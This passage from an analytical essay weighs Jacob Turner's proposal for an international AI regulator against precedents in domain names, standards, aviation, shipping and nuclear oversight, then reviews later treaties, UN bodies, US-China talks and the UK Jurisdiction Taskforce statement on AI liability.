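Lord Neuberger's foreword cites domain names in support of the new public institutions that Turner recommends. ICANN, which oversees them, is an awkward example because its private board makes the final decisions and governments only advise it. Froomkin's *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000) objected that the US government was using a private corporation to avoid the administrative procedures and constitutional limits that would have applied to a public agency. When the US government's contract with ICANN ended in 2016, no other public authority took over its role.

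Turner's use of ICANN is partly defensible. The case study appears in the part of chapter 6 about why countries would agree to a global code, and may be meant only to show that they will share rules when separate ones would hurt everybody. ICANN is good evidence for that, but it doesn't support his other claim, that the rule-maker should be public.

Even this agreement was reached reluctantly. At an ITU conference in Busan in 2014, Russia and other states pushed to give the ITU more control over the internet, and the United States led the opposition that defeated them. *Should the U.S. Reclaim Control of the Internet?* reports that some Americans resisted too. Senator Ted Cruz and Donald Trump opposed the handover, and in June 2018 the Trump administration opened a formal inquiry into it. American courts still have jurisdiction over ICANN, and American police can seize domain names linked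 to crime. Other countries would worry that the host of an AI agency had similar leverage over it.

ICANN has kept most countries on one root partly by refusing to take sides. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to cut off Russia's .ru domain. ICANN declined, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. An AI regulator that had to decide which systems were too dangerous to use could hardly be as neutral.

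### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards institutes, one for each country. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Both bring experts together to write voluntary technical specifications. An ISO draft generally passes if two-thirds of the countries working on it vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

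Turner's examples in the lecture were Wi-Fi, which is an IEEE standard, and cars, which are much the same to drive in Peru and in France. The Wi-Fi standard needs little enforcement, because a manufacturer that ignores it will sell laptops that can't connect to Wi-Fi networks. Other standards need large customers to write them into contracts or legislators to refer to them in laws. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

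Someone also has to check that companies comply with standards. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes a two-layer system in which certification bodies audit companies against ISO standards and an accreditation body examines them in turn. A company that fails its audit loses its certificate, and perhaps the customers who required it, but it has not broken the law.

Even standards that look purely technical can be political. When American and Soviet spacecraft were due to dock in 1975, existing docking systems had a "male" and a "female" half, and neither country wanted to supply the female one. According to E-International Relations, the engineers had to design a system with two identical halves.

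Turner saw something similar in China's role at ISO. He said in the lecture that ISO's new committee on AI had held its first meeting in China and that its first chairman came from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He thought this showed China's ambition to lead on AI rules, and added that Huawei might not have got the post after the later controversy over the company. The evidence is more mixed than he suggested. China was certainly taking standards seriously, but the American standards institute, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat, which nominates the chair under ISO's procedures.

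Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* argues that companies are more likely than hostile states to agree on standards, and gives the IEEE as its example. It also warns that heavy lobbying by the big technology companies amounts to regulatory capture, a danger Turner also raises. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* proposes keeping the standards bodies central but giving poorer countries and civil society better access to them.

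The committee has published several standards since Turner's lecture. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), specifies how an organisation should manage AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and likely effects of its systems, and set objectives. Other standards cover risk management, impact assessment and the bodies that certify companies, and India has adopted two of the series as national standards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Certification also brings little legal benefit in the European Union. The EU's AI Act presumes that a system complies if it meets "harmonised" standards, which the EU lists in its official journal, and 42001 is not one of them.

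A laptop that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard won't connect, but a company can hold an ISO 42001 certificate and still sell a program that rejects good job applicants. ISO can help an AI regulator with vocabulary and testing methods, though somebody else still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and enforce that limit.

### Aviation

An airliner may pass over several countries in a day. They cannot inspect it in the air, so they have to rely on checks made elsewhere. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to make that possible. By a two-thirds vote, ICAO's council of 36 governments adopts standards on subjects including pilots' licences and accident investigations.

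ICAO's standards are less binding than they sound, because a country that can't or won't meet one may depart from it as long as it notifies ICAO of the difference. But countries have to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. If a country's requirements fall below that, a foreign government can turn its aircraft away.

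Since 1999 ICAO has also audited governments, examining the national regulator rather than the airlines. In 2015 it found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, and ICAO published a warning. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

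ICAO's handling of Thailand is probably the closest match to the enforcement plan in *Robot Rules*, in which an international agency works through national regulators. ICAO published a finding, and other governments acted on it because they controlled their own airports. ICAO itself didn't ban any Thai aircraft, and it can't fine its members as the EU can. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups ICAO with the shipping agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, as bodies that monitor whether governments adopt good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would also set standards and monitor compliance.

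Aviation had advantages that AI lacks. Microsoft points out in a report on AI governance that ICAO dates from the end of the Second World War, when governments were more willing to make formal treaty commitments. Engineers also have a good idea of what makes an aircraft safe, and a certified design may stay in service for decades. An ICAO standard takes about two years to adopt, which is acceptable for equipment such as runway lights. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that international rule-making takes years, while AI systems change monthly or even weekly. It describes ICAO and its shipping counterpart as useful guides to setting common standards and tracing the causes of accidents, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

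### Shipping

Ships crossed borders long before software did, and their owners are skilled at choosing which country's law applies to them. Every ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country has the main duty to ensure its safety. Governments agree the rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits governments but cannot detain ships. Its conventions cover safety, pollution and crew training.

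Shipowners can usually register a ship in a country with which it has almost no connection, often to save on taxes and wages or to avoid strict supervision. Critics call this a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the largest registered fleets, and a company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. This is the kind of regulatory arbitrage Turner fears for AI. Registers earn fees from every ship, so a government that enforces the rules strictly may lose income to a more lenient one.

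The most effective response came from the ports. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it and can ban repeat offenders. The authorities also rank flags by how their ships perform and inspect ships under low-ranked flags more often, so a careless register inconveniences the shipowners who use it. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank among the better flags, which suggests that regulatory arbitrage need not end in a race to the bottom.

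Two of the IMO's legal devices would be useful to an AI agency. Under the main safety convention, technical amendments normally take effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object, so a few slow parliaments can't hold them up. Ports also must not treat ships from countries outside the convention more favourably than ships from members, so an owner gains nothing by registering in a country that refused to sign. A similar rule for AI would reduce the damage if a major country stayed out, because its developers would still face the common standard whenever they sold abroad.

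Port inspections don't affect ships that avoid the ports where they would be inspected. A "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers now carries sanctioned oil between countries that allow the trade, and some fly false flags. The AI equivalent would be a developer that doesn't want customers in well-regulated countries.

### Where an AI regulator would get its leverage

Shipping, aviation and domain names have very different rule-makers, but in each case somebody controls access to something the regulated party needs, whether a port, a runway or the root of the domain name system. That control matters more than whether the rules began as a treaty. ICANN gets registrars to comply without one, but nobody can enforce the Outer Space Treaty, which binds every major space power.

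The most obvious ways for an AI regulator to gain power over developers are to control access to the market for finished products or the supply of advanced chips and computing power. Controlling market access would work on companies that sell a service, but not on a model published for anyone to download, because the file, unlike an aircraft, doesn't have to arrive at a place where a regulator could stop it. Controlling chips could restrain a developer before training starts, but a few countries dominate the supply, and they would have to be willing to use that power for an international body as well as for themselves.

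Turner's precedents also leave open whether one agency should do all of this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many scholars reject copying any single institution, and that several would combine functions from bodies such as ICAO and the international climate panel. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues for a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different tasks. Space is already governed this way. The treaty sets principles, the ITU handles radio frequencies, and national regulators oversee private launches. The weakness of this arrangement is that a problem can fall outside every body's remit, as the Dutch case did.

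## How the proposal was received and what governments have done since

Reviewers liked *Robot Rules* but said much less about the international regulator than about the rest of the book. Michael Cross, reviewing it in the Law Gazette on 7 December 2018, admitted that he had opened the book "instinctively hostile" to new regulation for AI. By the end he agreed with Turner that current legal systems are badly equipped for AI. But he doubted the space precedent, and the part of the international plan he found more realistic, the Academy, would require the least from governments.

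Dent-Spargo, writing in the Robotics Law Journal on 1 April 2019, found the book persuasive and accessible. He summarised the chapter on institutions without judging the proposed regulator. He most warmly praised a much smaller proposal, to have a specialist panel or an auditing program check AI systems for bias at the design stage. He also wanted more concrete recommendations and a strong concluding chapter in place of the short epilogue, though he called this a minor complaint. The lack of a conclusion matters more for the proposed regulator, because a conclusion would have been the natural place to explain who would join it and who would pay for it.

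The Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review reviewed the book in *Book Reports* (2019). Turner's publisher credits the review to David Harel, probably by mistake, since Harel's name appears in it only as the author of a cited book. The reviewer thought every legislator should own a copy, and agreed that legislators, not judges, should write the rules. On international rules, the reviewer saw no consensus yet but thought countries could still start "a global talking shop", which would be far weaker than an agency with inspectors.

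The same reviewer regretted that Turner had not discussed how to prove anything about software in court, given that English law presumed that computers were reliable. An international inspector would have a similar problem, because someone must establish what a system did before anyone can penalise its developer.

### Chesterman's nuclear model

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, responds directly to chapter 6 in a single paragraph. He takes Turner to be proposing a body like ICANN and sees the appeal, but objects that ICANN only coordinates domain names and resolves disputes over them, while a global AI body would have to do more than technical coordination. He is right about ICANN but a little unfair to Turner, who also wants monitoring, inspections and sanctions, and looks elsewhere for models of them.

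Chesterman would model his own hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Countries without nuclear weapons got access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes in return for promising not to build a bomb, while the nuclear powers kept their military advantage for the time being.

A bargain of this kind would add an incentive that Turner's design lacks. Turner expects states to join largely for the sake of trade, which is a weak incentive for a country with no AI industry. Chesterman (2025) notes in a later essay, *Silicon Sovereigns*, that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about being left behind. But the agency would need a reward that it could also withhold, and it couldn't withhold AI models, because anyone can already download a fairly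 capable one. Computing power might work better, since it depends on physical data centres.

Chesterman would also give his agency a much shorter list of rules. Its main "red line" would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, along with any AI system that posed a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. States would also have to prevent anyone from deploying a system that could not be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. He compares this to the transponder that identifies an aircraft. A register of all AI systems would be unworkable, he thinks, because it might have to include every computer program, so he suggests a digital signature in the code that nobody may remove. (Hadfield's registers partly avoid this objection because they cover only the most advanced models and AI agents.)

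Turner wants general principles that apply across industries. Under Chesterman's plan, national law would deal with a program that ranked job applicants unfairly, and the agency would only check that someone could identify the company responsible. His plan would leave in place most of the trade barriers that worry Turner, but governments would have less to disagree about.

Turner leaves open who would run the agency, but the IAEA could be a model for this too. Its full membership meets once a year, while a smaller board of governments meets five times a year, appoints the head and judges whether countries are complying. When Chesterman wrote, the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million. It has no enforcement powers and relies in extreme cases on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement could not punish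 either of these countries, the two that matter most for AI.

By 2025 Chesterman himself saw "no appetite" among governments for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The UN Secretary-General had been enthusiastic about the idea, but the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, did not mention an agency. Chesterman also points out that the UN is badly suited to dealing directly with companies. Of the dozens of significant AI models Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, industry released all but three. A regulator made up only of states would therefore include few of the people who build AI. Turner would at least consult them when drawing up the rules.

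### The case for improving existing bodies

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, don't discuss Turner, but accepting their argument would mean dropping the central agency from his design. They describe two kinds of obstacle to global governance. The first is rivalry, since governments see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and no higher authority can assure them that others will keep an agreement. The second is that the international institutions that might build trust are functioning poorly, with more members than they were designed for, harder problems and overlapping responsibilities. Several standards bodies work on AI, for example, so a company can choose the one that suits it.

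Roberts and colleagues also have evidence against starting with broad propositions, as Turner would. All the G20 countries support fairness in AI, but in the EU this has meant restrictions on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Recommendations have worked little better. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted one on AI ethics in 2021. By the time Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and the others faced no consequences.

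Roberts and colleagues consider an IAEA for AI unviable because its fixed mandate would soon be outdated, governments disagree about what counts as harm, and it would need unprecedented access to private companies' work. They also think it would be more vulnerable to regulatory capture than the IAEA, because technology companies have so much money at stake. They prefer coordinating existing bodies. The OECD, perhaps with a mandate from the G20, could supply expert advice, rankings and common measurements, which governments, campaigners and companies could use to put pressure on each other.

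Their case is stronger against a central agency meant to govern everything about AI than against a narrow one. They argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials, but they also observe that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated and that the United States has restricted chip exports to hold China back. They suggest that agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, which makes the obstacle more political than technical.

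Their favourite precedent is climate policy, which became more decentralised after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. Countries have made many more pledges since then, but global emissions have continued to rise, so a looser system may well be easier to join and still achieve too little.

### What governments have agreed

In 2018, Canada and France announced a panel whose purpose Turner found unclear. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with a secretariat at the OECD. Chesterman recounts that the United States first refused to join, then changed its mind, citing the need to counter China's approach. China was not a member, so the partnership was a coalition of like-minded countries. Roberts and colleagues found that even this narrower group had made little progress towards meaningful agreements.

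#### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to the treaty Turner wanted is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and the EU ratified it in May 2026. It requires each party to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess risks, give people a way to complain and consider whether to ban some uses.

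The convention combines several of Turner's legal tools. It sets broad principles and lets each country decide how to apply them, which is close to subsidiarity. Its obligations also vary in force. Governments must apply them to their own use of AI, but for private companies they can either apply the obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Governments do not have to apply the convention to national security, and it excludes national defence.

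Parties to the treaty must report their actions to a conference of all the parties, and each must have a domestic body to oversee compliance. There are no international inspectors, and the conference cannot fine a government or a company. The treaty also has no equivalent of the power in aviation to turn away an unsafe foreign product. A country could fairly easily meet its obligations while a developer on its territory trained a dangerous model.

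Roberts and colleagues had warned that countries ratify Council of Europe conventions slowly, and that states left out of drafting earlier conventions have refused to join them because they considered them illegitimate. China took no part in drafting this one. The United States signed it, but isn't bound to carry it out unless it also ratifies it.

#### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report. The dialogue brings governments and others together to compare approaches. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

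Like Turner's Academy, the panel is meant to give governments a shared body of knowledge. But the Academy would train officials, who could then write laws at home, while the panel summarises research. The General Assembly told the panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't recommend a ban. Both bodies leave out military AI, and neither can write rules, inspect developers or penalise anyone.

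The dialogue is more or less the global talking shop that the 2019 reviewer wanted. It includes the many countries that other initiatives leave out. Chesterman cites a UN finding that the G7 members had joined all of the most prominent international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Wide membership hasn't secured the support of the United States, which voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's first members.

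#### The United States and China

The two countries have instead begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

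The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

The talks most resemble the early space diplomacy that Turner cites as a precedent, but they have not produced a text like the Outer Space Treaty. Without one, nobody can tell whether a soldier who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by a computer is "involved" in the decision. The incident channel is more practical and resembles the emergency role that Chesterman gives his agency. States agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents only after the Soviet Union initially kept silent about Chernobyl in 1986.

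The talks have produced no common code for companies, no inspections and no penalties, but they do involve the two governments that any serious agency would need.

### Is the slate still blank?

Turner's hope for common rules rested on his claim in 2019 that most countries had a blank slate on AI. He was right that few had passed laws specifically about AI, but privacy, discrimination and product liability laws already applied to companies that used it. Even then, an international code would have had to fit around those laws.

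Several large markets have since adopted AI rules. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, starting with bans on practices such as social scoring. China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on public generative AI services since 2023. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and imposes no fines. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, but California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Britain still has no general AI law.

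Chesterman wrote in May 2025 that states outside the EU had been wary of new AI laws because they feared losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. His description fits Japan better than China. It also supports Turner's concern about regulatory arbitrage, since the expectation that companies would move was keeping governments from regulating.

Turner's claim remains partly true, because most countries still have no general AI law and could adopt a model law without repealing much. The harder task now is reconciling the laws of the EU, China and South Korea, where companies have spent money on complying and officials have jobs enforcing them. An agency founded in 2019 could have proposed the first draft of such laws, but one founded now would probably have to begin with smaller things, such as getting each country to accept the others' test results.

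### Turner's later work

Turner has continued to work on international rules for AI. He wrote the international regulation chapter of *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook for practising lawyers, and published a chapter on the subject with Leah Gardner in 2024. According to his profile at Fountain Court Chambers, where he is a barrister, he has advised part of the British government on AI governance and a Middle Eastern country on drafting AI regulations. He has also advised Interpol and a UN research institute on guidance for the use of AI in policing, and given seminars to the Chinese government and military at the UN's invitation.

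Turner has used one of the enforcement systems he studied in the book. He acted for a campaign group that complained under the OECD Guidelines to Britain's National Contact Point about a major accountancy firm. The Contact Point accepted the complaint and called on the firm to change its global human rights policies.

Turner also represented Stephen Thaler, who wanted to patent inventions that he said an AI system had devised. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be human under the existing Patents Act. The judges did not decide whether the law ought to protect inventions made by machines. The case illustrates Turner's complaint about leaving policy to the courts, since years of litigation settled only how to read the current Act.

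#### The statement on liability for AI harms

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Turner was one of its six authors. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge responsible for civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. The statement deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately.

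The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Victims can bring established claims such as negligence, product liability and breach of contract. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, and a professional may be negligent for using AI badly or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

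Helping to write the statement does not show that Turner has changed his mind, though the statement and his book can seem to conflict. The law firm Wiggin understood the statement to mean that English law is "largely well-equipped" for AI, while Cross took from *Robot Rules* that legal systems were "inadequately equipped". Both phrases are the commentators' own, and the two works ask different questions. The taskforce was explaining the law as it stands, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* noted of the draft. In the book, Turner was asking what the law should become as AI grows more independent. A lawyer can consistently believe that judges will find an answer and that Parliament could find a better one, and Turner had already accepted in 2019 that courts could go on holding designers responsible for a time.

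Turner had worried that victims might have nobody to sue. The statement gives them more reason to expect a remedy, but it also concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee in later uses. For example, a clinic might use such a model to sort appointment requests, and the model might drop an urgent one for a reason nobody could have predicted. The patient can sue the clinic if it failed to check the results properly. If the clinic took reasonable care, a negligence claim may fail against both the clinic and the developer. English law has always left some accidents uncompensated in this way, but Turner's concern would be justified if AI made them much more common.

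The statement may also do some of what Turner wanted from a rule-maker. The taskforce could address questions before anyone brought a case, and it consulted the public on a draft. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) finds that the final version takes largely the same position as the draft but analyses it more fully, for example on duties that an organisation cannot delegate. The statement doesn't bind judges, but English courts have followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, and later legislation reflected it, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

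The taskforce cannot order a safety test or stop a release, and its statement covers only England and Wales. A company that sells the same program in France and Japan will have to work out who is liable under each country's law.
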